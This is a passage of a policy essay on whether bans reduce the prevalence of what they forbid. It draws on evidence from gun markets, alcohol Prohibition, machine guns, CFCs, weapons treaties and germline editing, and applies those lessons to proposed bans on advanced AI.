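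Illegal goods also cost more and are harder to get. *Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) draws largely on interviews in a high-crime area of Chicago, which had essentially banned handguns in 1982. Local brokers sold most guns for $150 to $350, while websites listed most pistols from the same manufacturers at $50 to $100. One young man had paid $50 for ten bullets, when the same money would have bought 500 legally. Brokers said that 30% to 40% of their attempted deals failed. Only one of 17 regular thieves reported being able to find a gun in less than a week.

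The handgun ban probably did little to make guns hard to buy. Cook and colleagues found that it didn't reduce the city's already low rate of gun ownership. They think guns were hard to buy mainly because few people owned them and because police concentrated on guns. Drug gangs were well placed to sell guns but mostly avoided it, because a gun arrest would have drawn police attention to their more profitable drug business. If this is right, enforcement made more difference than the text of the law.

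The gun market was also "thin", meaning it had few buyers and sellers. Cook and colleagues estimated at most 1,400 gun sales a year in the area, compared with at least 200,000 cocaine sales. When an illegal market is thin, each person who leaves makes it harder for the others to find someone to trade with, so more may leave. Modest enforcement can then have a large effect. The drug market was big enough for sellers to build reputations and for customers to know where to go. An AI service that reaches customers worldwide through a single website is more like the drug market.

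Secrecy also tends to lower quality. Sellers in Chicago discouraged buyers from test-firing guns, so a buyer could easily end up with one that didn't work. An AI developer in hiding couldn't recruit openly or learn from millions of users, and would probably make a worse product than a legal company with the same budget.

A ban may also change what people consider acceptable. CrimeSolutions describes the theory that people and companies learn what behaviour is wrong from the law, and that people are more likely to report something they know is illegal. An engineer who would once have found a project merely distasteful might refuse to work on it or tell a regulator. This is plausible, but it needs better evidence, because CrimeSolutions rates these laws as ineffective against companies on the same page.

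### Displacement and substitution

Some people who lose one supplier will find another, and this displacement reduces the effect of a ban. If a ban closes services that account for a share s of all use, and a share d of that use moves elsewhere, total use falls by s × (1 − d). For example, if the closed services accounted for 80% of all use and half of that moves elsewhere, total use falls by 40%.

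Enforcement in one place doesn't always displace crime to another. Nagin cites a review of nine evaluations of extra policing in high-crime places. The review found no material displacement to the surrounding streets, and in some cases crime fell there too. But criminals may be reluctant to move for reasons that don't apply online. A gun buyer in Chicago could have sent a girlfriend or wife with a clean record to a licensed shop in the suburbs, yet few local guns seem to have come from there. A gang leader said that most of his people had never been outside their own four or five blocks. Someone looking for a forbidden AI service only has to search for another website, so displacement is likely to be greater.

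Users can also switch to a different product. In Becker's model, the number of offences depends partly on what people could gain from legal activities or from other offences. A ban should therefore work better when a legal alternative gives most users what they wanted. But the alternative may also do harm. An employer who can no longer buy software that reads workers' emotions might buy software that counts their keystrokes. Use of the banned system would fall, but the workers might be no better off.

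### Whom a leaky law stops

Most of these pressures work best on people who have little to gain from the banned thing or much to lose by getting caught. Casual users give up when the payment page stops working, while determined users will pay more and search longer. Commercial firms have much to lose because they have bank accounts, investors and a registered address.

A ban can reduce prevalence much more than danger if the people who evade it are the most dangerous users. Suppose 900 casual users each pose one unit of risk and 100 determined users each pose ten, for a total of 1,900 units. A ban that stops all the casual users and none of the determined ones reduces the number of users by 90% but the risk by only about 47%.

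But determined people don't always succeed. According to Cook and Ludwig's *Transactions Costs in the Underground Gun Market*, criminals differ mainly in their connections. Some are well connected and get guns easily, while others find it difficult and expensive. The thieves in Chicago had strong motives, but most still had to wait. A ban on an AI system might similarly stop some dangerous people who lack money, skill or contacts, and fail to stop some harmless people who have all three.

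Opponents of gun control have long argued that if a government outlaws guns, only outlaws will have them. Similarly, a ban on AI could take the technology away from careful companies and leave it to criminals and hostile states. This objection has some merit, because careful companies are the easiest to stop and some of them use AI to defend others.

The usual answer is that outlaws depend on what legal markets produce. According to Cook and colleagues, few American criminals buy guns directly from licensed dealers, but many of their guns were once legally owned. Americans privately owned 200 to 250 million guns at the time, and thieves stole more than 500,000 a year. Private owners also sold two to three million guns a year with little regulation. If there were fewer legal guns, criminals would have fewer to steal or buy.

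Criminals who use AI depend on legal producers at least as much. Most have neither the money nor the chips to train a frontier model, so they use one that a legal company trained. If legal companies stopped making more capable models, these criminals would have nothing newer to steal or download. They would keep any models they already had, so the argument is stronger for future capabilities than for existing ones. It also doesn't apply to a government with its own laboratories and a secure supply of chips.

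### Why enforcement depends on the definition

Regulators can't punish violations, and banks can't refuse to finance them, unless they can tell which systems are illegal. Some proposals would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such a rule can't take effect until the harm has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) This slightly overstates the problem, because a court could in principle apply the rule beforehand. But the prosecutor would have to prove a forecast about which experts disagree, so even a company that regulators were watching closely would be very unlikely to be punished.

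Another LessWrong writer had pointed out that courts apply vague terms all the time. The lawyer replies that society can survive a court confusing murder with manslaughter, but might not survive one mistake about a superintelligence. Vagueness does help with cautious companies, which will stay well away from anything the ban might cover. But a reckless company will use the uncertainty to argue that its system is legal, so a vague ban is even more likely to restrain mainly the careful companies.

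The lawyer recommends banning measurable precursors of the danger, as nuclear arms control does with thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. An inspector can weigh plutonium without predicting whether anyone will start a war. The lawyer also wants strict liability, which American export controls already apply to restricted software. This would make enforcement easier because the authorities wouldn't have to prove intent or carelessness.

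For AI, the easiest precursor to measure is training compute. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. It would be legal under a cap of 10²⁵, but doubling both numbers would bring it to 2.4 × 10²⁵ and make it illegal. Inspectors could estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they ran, without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

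But compute is only a proxy for danger. The lawyer expects companies to comply technically with a compute cap while defeating its purpose, much as multinationals legally avoid tax. A developer could stop just below the cap and then improve the model through post-training, or let it use more compute on each answer. Better training methods would also produce more capable models within the same limit.

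The lawyer would prefer to ban dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to replicate autonomously or acquire resources on a large scale. These are closer to the actual danger, but nobody can test a model for them until it is at least partly trained, and testers may miss an ability that a user later discovers. A legislature could use a compute threshold to decide which projects need a licence and inspections, and capability tests during training to decide which of those have to stop.

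## What did bans on alcohol, machine guns and CFCs do to their prevalence?

Alcohol, machine guns and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam) are all easier to define than a dangerous AI system. A chemist can measure the alcohol in a drink or identify a gas, and a police laboratory can test whether a gun keeps firing while someone holds down the trigger. Despite these clear definitions, many people and firms broke each ban. The results ranged from the US alcohol ban, which the country repealed after fourteen years, to the CFC treaty, which has nearly eliminated what it prohibits.

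### Alcohol

National Prohibition began in January 1920. The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned making, selling, transporting, importing or exporting intoxicating drinks, which Congress defined as those with at least 0.5% alcohol, including beer and wine. Buying and drinking alcohol remained legal. Doctors could still prescribe whiskey, churches could use wine, and the law was lenient about homemade cider and wine. The country repealed the amendment in December 1933.

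Prevalence here means how much alcohol people drank. Illegal sales leave no tax records, so economists have had to infer consumption from its effects. Miron and Zwiebel's 1991 paper, *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. The usual measures are deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. Researchers can see how much each measure changes with drinking in years when alcohol was legal, then use that relationship to estimate consumption from the figures for the 1920s.

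Miron and Zwiebel estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then climbed back to 60–70% over the next several years. It hardly changed immediately after repeal and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the ban initially reduced drinking by about 70%, but by only 30–40% by the time it ended.

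Each proxy has faults. The liver can partly recover when someone stops drinking, so cirrhosis deaths fall soon after consumption does, but new drinking may take years or decades to kill anyone. Cirrhosis figures would therefore reflect the early fall in drinking but miss much of the rebound, which makes Prohibition look more successful than it was. Arrest numbers change sooner after drinking does, but they also depend on how willing the police are to arrest drunks. This is a good reason to use several series, as Miron and Zwiebel did.

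It is harder to tell how much of the fall the ban caused, because Americans were already drinking less when it began. According to the history website Brewminate, the average adult drank about 2.5 gallons of pure alcohol a year between 1900 and 1915, but only two gallons in 1916. The size of the fall therefore depends heavily on the baseline. If drinking in the late 1920s was 65% of the 2.5-gallon level, it was about 1.6 gallons, which is 35% below the 1900-1915 level but only 19% below the 1916 level.

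Many states had also gone dry before 1920, at different times, so researchers can compare them with states that hadn't. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) made this comparison and found that state prohibitions had a minimal effect on cirrhosis. It suggested that earlier federal policies against alcohol might explain part of the decline in cirrhosis before 1920, and estimated that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by only about 10–20%. The state results may understate what a ban can do, since drinkers in a dry state could often get alcohol from a wet one.

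Much of the doubt about Prohibition thus comes from one of the economists who estimated the 70% fall. The two results are compatible because the earlier paper estimated how much people drank, while the later one tried to isolate the law's effect. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) considered why that effect might be small. Drinkers may not care much about price, or the ban may have made alcohol more attractive by forbidding it. He also found some support in the data for a third explanation, that Prohibition didn't raise prices substantially. Illegal sellers have to hide from the police, but they also avoid alcohol taxes and regulations, and these savings can offset much of the cost of hiding.

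Alcohol was also easy to supply. Anyone can make it from sugar or fruit, yeast and water, so closing the breweries and distilleries removed the largest producers but didn't stop others from making it. Smugglers brought in more from Canada and the Caribbean. The federal government started with roughly 1,500 enforcement agents, about one for every 70,000 people, and some states gave them little help. Maryland never passed an enforcement law of its own, and New York repealed its law in 1923.

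Repeal provides better evidence than the start of the ban, because counties and cities legalised alcohol at different times after 1933. VoxEU's *Legalise it* reports research comparing infant deaths in "wet" counties, which allowed sales, with those in neighbouring dry counties and elsewhere. Infant mortality rose by similar amounts in wet counties and their dry neighbours, presumably because people crossed the border to buy alcohol. The researchers attributed 4,493 extra infant deaths a year to repeal. They had some evidence that problem drinkers drank more during pregnancy, but couldn't rule out other causes. If they are right, Prohibition was still limiting some of the most harmful drinking in its last years, even though total consumption barely changed when it ended.

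Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found that when a city legalised alcohol, its death rate from accidents other than car accidents fell by 11.6%. These include accidental poisonings, and illegal alcohol often contained poisonous substances. Prohibition therefore seems to have reduced how much people drank but made each drink more dangerous, so harm probably fell less than consumption did.

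### Machine guns

Under US law, a machine gun is a gun that fires more than one shot for a single pull of the trigger. The National Firearms Act of 1934 let civilians own machine guns but required them to register the guns with the federal government and imposed a $200 tax on making or transferring one. The tax roughly doubled the price of a Thompson submachine gun, which gangsters had made famous. Congress never adjusted the tax for inflation, so by the mid-1980s it had lost nearly nine-tenths of its real value.

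In 1986 Congress added a ban on new supply. Civilians may keep and trade machine guns that people lawfully owned before 19 May of that year, but they may not own newer ones. The police and armed forces are exempt. The legal civilian stock can therefore only shrink. It is somewhat under 200,000 guns, a tiny fraction of the firearms Americans own, and each usually costs more than $10,000.

People rarely use registered machine guns in crimes, and published accounts generally count only a handful of murders with them since 1934. This is limited evidence that the law works, because anyone who pays that much, submits fingerprints and waits for federal approval is unlikely to be planning a crime. The law's main effect would be to keep other people from getting machine guns, and nobody has a good estimate of how many it has stopped. Machine guns might have remained uncommon anyway, since they are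 expensive and ordinary guns are enough for most crimes. Still, they stayed scarce for about eight decades, while Americans bought other guns in enormous numbers.

Machine guns are now becoming less scarce because of conversion devices, which are small, cheap parts that make an ordinary semi-automatic gun fire like a machine gun. The law classes the device as a machine gun, so civilians cannot legally own a new one. Their prevalence is also hard to measure, and the best available indicator is how many the authorities recover. The gun-control group Everytown cites federal figures of 5,454 recoveries between 2017 and 2021, up 570% from the previous five years, which implies about 800 in the earlier period. The US Justice Department reports that yearly recoveries rose by 784% between 2019 and 2023.

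Growth in police investigations explains only a little of this increase. Requests to the federal firearms agency, ATF, to trace the origin of guns that police recovered grew by less than half between 2019 and 2023, while conversion devices became about six times as common relative to traced guns. Between 2017 and 2021, the devices were still a small part of gun crime, with roughly one for every 350 traced guns.

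Some of the increase may come from better records. CBS News reported from Minnesota that ATF gave conversion devices their own tracing category in 2023. Minnesota agencies asked for traces on 26 machine guns in 2022 and 30 in 2023, a far slower rise than the national one for conversion devices. Police who know what to look for will also find more of the devices. But records would have had to improve enormously to make a flat trend look like a nearly ninefold rise in four years.

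The law on machine guns has hardly changed since 1986, so a change in the law can't explain the rise. Instead, the law became easier to evade. Someone who wants automatic fire no longer has to find one of a fixed number of old weapons, because he can add an illegal part to a legal gun. Some people can make the parts themselves. ATF describes a case in which investigators found several conversion devices together with 3D-printed gun components and a working printed pistol. The federal government set up a national task force in September 2024 to combat the devices, but it has no small group of licensed factories to inspect, as it does for complete machine guns.

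### CFCs

CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields the Earth's surface from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to reduce CFCs, and every country has since ratified it. The treaty limits how much of each substance a country may produce and consume, where consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Later amendments required rich countries to stop producing and importing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with some exemptions.

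Developing countries also get money to switch to other chemicals. The treaty's fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). An AI ban that only threatened punishment would lack this incentive.

How much the treaty has achieved depends on what one measures. KT Press reports that the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Emissions have fallen less. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that yearly emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in foam, fell 85%, from a peak of about 350,000 tonnes in the late 1980s to 54,000 tonnes between 2002 and 2012. The amount in the air has fallen least. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone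 hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have declined by only a third since about 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole.

These figures differ because the treaty controls new production but doesn't remove the CFCs that factories have already made. In 2008, old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, enough to sustain emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 26 years. Once the gas escapes, it stays in the atmosphere for decades, so concentrations would have remained high for a long time even with perfect compliance.

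Compliance wasn't perfect in the 1990s either. Rich countries stopped production while developing countries could still make CFCs legally, and millions of cars and refrigerators in the United States and Europe still needed refilling. Smugglers bought the gas where it was legal and cheap and sold it where it was scarce, often by labelling new CFCs as recycled, and Miami became a notorious port of entry. Most estimates at the time put the illegal trade in the low tens of thousands of tonnes a year. That was a large criminal business, but only a few per cent of the roughly one million tonnes of CFCs the world produced each year in the late 1980s. Smuggling declined as the old equipment wore out and foreign supplies ran low.

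A more surprising violation came after the final deadline. Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, so its concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster as less of it leaked from old foam. Montzka and colleagues found that the decline slowed by about half after 2012. Their simplest model implied that emissions had risen to 67,000 tonnes a year, 13,000 more than before.

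Montzka and colleagues considered other explanations for the slower decline. Changes in high-altitude winds could slow it without any new emissions, and their more detailed models suggested that these changes might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But winds alone couldn't explain why the difference in concentration between the hemispheres had grown by 50%. Most CFCs come from the north and take time to mix southward, so a larger difference usually means that somebody is releasing more. Old foam was also an unlikely source, because it would have had to start leaking twice as fast as it had fifteen years earlier. They concluded that somebody was producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

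The first clue to the location came from an observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from Asia in autumn. After 2012, samples taken there with high levels of other industrial gases from eastern Asia also began to contain more CFC-11. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) combined measurements from stations much closer to the source, on islands in South Korea and Japan, with weather data to simulate where each plume of pollution had come from. Some of the researchers explained in Dialogue Earth that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was about half of the global increase, and the source of the rest remained unknown.

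Air samples can show where a violation is happening but not who is responsible. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the measurements did not reveal which industry the emissions came from. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that its investigations on the ground had exposed massive illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese makers of polyurethane foam (EIA, 2021). The manufacturers probably used CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well, while the legal alternatives were getting more expensive.

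China began inspections in 2018, closed some illegal plants and announced tougher enforcement. Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the violation. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits China's crackdown. Most of the evidence supports this, although production in eastern China seems to have started falling in 2017 or 2018, perhaps before the discovery became public in May 2018. Inspectors found far less illegal production than the air measurements implied, so if enforcement caused the fall, many producers must have stopped without being caught.

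The violation thus lasted about five years before anyone announced it and mostly ended within another year or so. Even at its height, CFC-11 emissions were about 80% below their 1980s peak. But the illegal foam contains between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11, some of which will leak for decades. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's emissions of CFC-12, another of these gases and once a common refrigerant, have kept falling.

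A legal exemption may now do more damage than the illegal foam. The treaty lets manufacturers use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks (raw materials for other chemicals) because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

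### Suppliers, substitutes and visibility

The three bans differed in how many people could supply the banned product. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs in the 1980s, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could regulate these companies directly, and later evaders still needed chemical plants. During Prohibition, almost any household could make alcohol. Making a reliable machine gun used to take a factory or a skilled gunsmith, but more people can make one now that conversion devices can turn semi-automatic guns into automatic ones. The number of people able to supply a banned AI system could grow in the same way. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, but someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model starts with a mostly finished product, as the buyer of a conversion device does.

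Legal substitutes also mattered. People who buy a refrigerator want it to be cold and rarely care which gas is inside, so manufacturers could change the gas without losing customers. Drinkers wanted alcohol itself, so soft drinks didn't replace it. Semi-automatic guns satisfied most people who might otherwise have wanted a machine gun, which probably helped the law for decades, but conversion devices now turn those guns into machine guns. Even a good substitute has to stay affordable, as the Chinese foam makers showed when they went back to CFC-11.

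The bans also differed in how soon authorities could learn that they were failing and how precisely they could locate the problem. CFC violations were unusually hard to hide because scientists in other countries could measure the emissions in the air without permission to enter a factory. Illegal drinking left only indirect traces in hospital and police records, some of them years later. A conversion device usually goes unnoticed until police find it or somebody fires the gun.

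Detecting a violation doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is a by-product of chemical manufacturing, and a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires factories to destroy it. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that the world released 14,000 tonnes in 2023, five times what countries' own figures implied. Air samples from the South Korean island where monitoring helped expose the CFC-11 violation suggest that China kept emitting large amounts after it ratified the amendment in 2021. Only about two dozen Chinese factories are involved, and incinerators can destroy 99.9% of the gas at little cost, so the emissions probably continue because the governments with authority over the plants aren't enforcing the requirement.

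## What have bans on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on germline editing achieved?

Like the rule on HFC-23, weapons treaties rely on governments to enforce them, and some governments would rather break them. Violations can also do more harm. The Montreal Protocol survived several years of illegal foam-making in China, but one more nuclear-armed government could start a war that kills millions. However, there are few actors to stop, since only states have built nuclear weapons so far, and relatively few laboratories and fertility clinics could edit a human embryo and bring it to birth.

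### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. In *The President's News Conference*, President Kennedy (1963) said he feared that there would be ten by 1970, and that one of his successors in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the bomb. He called this the greatest possible danger.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from a Stockholm peace research institute, lists the original four (with Russia in place of the Soviet Union), China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Nine is 40% below the bottom of Kennedy's range and 64% below the top. But Kennedy gave those figures while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so they reflect a politician's fear and are a poor baseline for measuring what any treaty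 achieved.

The main treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear materials. In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Every country is a member except India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, which never joined, and North Korea, which left in 2003.

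Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly since then. Six countries acquired them between 1945 and 1967, about one every four years, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having them. Only four more have acquired them since (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), about one every fifteen years. South Africa later dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons they had inherited.

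The safety gained by having nine nuclear powers rather than 25 depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from quarrels between nuclear-armed states, the number of pairs matters more than the number of states. Twenty-five states form 300 pairs and nine form 36, so reducing the number of states by 64% reduces the number of pairs by 88%. The danger may fall by less than that, because most pairs have no quarrel and the nine include India and Pakistan, which fought briefly in May 2025.

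The treaty has done much less to shrink arsenals. SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and that Russia and the United States own about 83% of the usable ones. The total has been falling since the end of the Cold War as both countries take old warheads apart, but SIPRI expects it to start rising soon.

### Did the treaty make the difference?

The slower spread of nuclear weapons doesn't prove that the treaty slowed it, because governments chose whether to join. If 80 out of 100 countries never wanted a bomb and signed, while the 20 that did want one stayed out, the members would have a perfect record without the treaty having changed anyone's plans. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this as the main obstacle to measuring the treaty's effect. Some members never wanted nuclear weapons,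 some wanted them but joined under pressure, and in others a later government may have regretted joining. Researchers can't tell these countries apart, because every government has a reason to say it never wanted a bomb.

Of 13 early statistical studies that looked for a link between the treaty and proliferation, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for self-selection by estimating how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, then comparing members with very similar non-members. According to CSIS, they put the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, which is 83% lower. They also found that members were less likely to get them.

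This method can match countries only on what researchers can observe, and a government planning a secret bomb hides the signs. The start and end dates of some programmes are also uncertain, and so few countries have built a bomb that reclassifying a handful of events might change the result. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, but a smaller one could still mean that the true effect is well below 83%.

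States do seem to self-select into related treaties. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied the 109 states eligible to join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones and found that those with military conflicts or nuclear resources were less likely to ratify. The NPT probably reduced the number of nuclear programmes, but because of self-selection, nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

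American protection may have mattered as much as the treaty. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an article against AI treaties, argues that most US allies stopped short of nuclear weapons because they believed the United States would defend them. This influence is hard to separate from the treaty's. When South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, the United States threatened to withdraw its support. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and soon gave up the programme. Because the treaty existed, the United States could use its leverage as an ally to ask for a standard promise that inspectors could check.

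The evidence on sanctions is harder to interpret. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear bombs in 1998, the United States imposed economic sanctions on both and waived nearly all of them by the end of the year. The threat of sanctions may still deter other governments. Those most afraid of sanctions may never start a weapons programme, in which case sanctions fall mostly on the governments that care least about them. Punishment is also uneven. In the *Enforcement* chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow finds that countries that violate nonproliferation agreements are less likely to face severe penalties if they belong to more of these agreements.

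Kaplow also argues that a country's compliance depends on whether other countries comply. Each year with few violations makes states more confident that others will keep their promises, and therefore more likely to keep their own. Widespread cheating has the opposite effect. If he is right, a weapons ban can last for decades despite a few violators and then collapse quickly.

Finally, the materials are scarce. A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains an explosion, and raising that share to the roughly 90% bomb-makers want usually takes thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant to extract it from the spent fuel. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. In response, seven exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed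 on a list of export controls in 1977.

These controls did not stop every sale. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Libya never built a working enrichment plant from what it bought, and it gave up its programme in 2003. Even with stolen designs and smuggled parts, a buyer had to do years of difficult industrial work.

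### "Didn't stop the spread"

The Washington Free Beacon article claims that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "didn't stop the spread of nukes" and that a similar treaty won't rein in AI. It counts five recognised nuclear powers when the treaty was ratified and four more since. That count is slightly unfair, because Israel almost certainly had a bomb before the treaty opened for signature, and India and Pakistan never joined it. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

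That leaves North Korea, which joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty partly worked even here. Neither the treaty nor the IAEA can punish violators, so Peh and Park think people should judge them partly by whether they expose violations. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The discovery led to action at the United Nations and to a 1994 deal with the United States, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production for about eight years.

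The deal probably delayed the North Korean bomb. But exposing a violator is a lenient standard of success if it gets the weapon anyway, and SIPRI thinks North Korea may now have around 60 warheads. Inspectors also miss some violations. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq did some of its secret weapons work next to buildings that the IAEA was inspecting. The agency later gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them.

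Iran may be the next exception. It has about 441 kg (972 pounds) of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, according to an IAEA report described in JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Inspectors haven't seen the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. A 2015 agreement kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb, until the United States left the agreement in 2018. On 12 November 2026, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader asked the authorities to study leaving the NPT, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). Iran remains a member for now and officially says it doesn't want a bomb.

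More countries got the bomb despite the treaty, but that doesn't mean controls failed. The Washington Free Beacon article itself says that American power did far more than treaties to prevent proliferation. If so, outside pressure kept a dangerous technology out of many countries' hands, and the dispute is over which kind of pressure was responsible.

The article's argument about guarantees is better. Allies could do without nuclear weapons because a nuclear power promised to protect them, but according to the article, Washington probably can't offer anything comparable for AI. The article argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools in the hope that someone else would punish an attacker. This seems right for tools that governments need every day for defence, though the United States could perhaps offer a rough equivalent by giving allies access to its own defensive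 models. The argument is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which nobody relies on yet and which might endanger its own builders.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, make or keep biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, yet at about the time it signed, it began greatly expanding its own biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

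In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but no outsider had the right to inspect the site, and Russia admitted to the biological weapons programme only in 1992. By then the violation had lasted seventeen years from when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, compared with about five years for the secret CFC-11 production that scientists detected by measuring the atmosphere.

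Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss real violations and might expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. The first objection has some merit, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a laboratory can clean it out before inspectors arrive.

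The lack of inspections also makes it very hard to tell what the convention has achieved. No government now admits to having biological weapons, though the United States believes that Russia and North Korea still have programmes. No state has used them on a large scale since the Second World War. But armies had other reasons to avoid weapons that act slowly and can infect their own soldiers, and the United States gave up its programme in 1969, before the convention existed.

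The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is stricter. Members must declare their stockpiles and destroy them while international inspectors watch. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes between them, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. This is about as complete a reduction in the quantity of a weapon as any ban has achieved.

However, a member can keep or make weapons that it does not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators found that its air force used sarin again in 2017, so the government had kept some or made more. The air force also dropped chlorine, an industrial chemical that members may own but may not use as a weapon. In February 2026 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation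 was still calling for help to destroy what remained.

An assassination takes only a small amount of nerve agent. North Korea, which never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, is widely thought to have ordered the murder of its leader's half-brother with the nerve agent VX in 2017. In September 2017, inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Six months later, somebody attacked a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent invented by Soviet scientists. Britain blames Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies it.

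*Our WMD treaties are working* argues that the nuclear, biological and chemical agreements have curbed the spread and use of these weapons, some more than others. The argument is convincing for chemical attacks that require tonnes of material, because large stocks are hard to hide and slow to replace. But poisoning one person takes so little that a treaty could remove 99% of the world's supply and still leave more than enough. A ban on AI will face a similar limit if an attacker needs only one surviving copy of a dangerous model.

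### Gene-edited children

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. Dozens of countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. A third child from the same project was born the next year.

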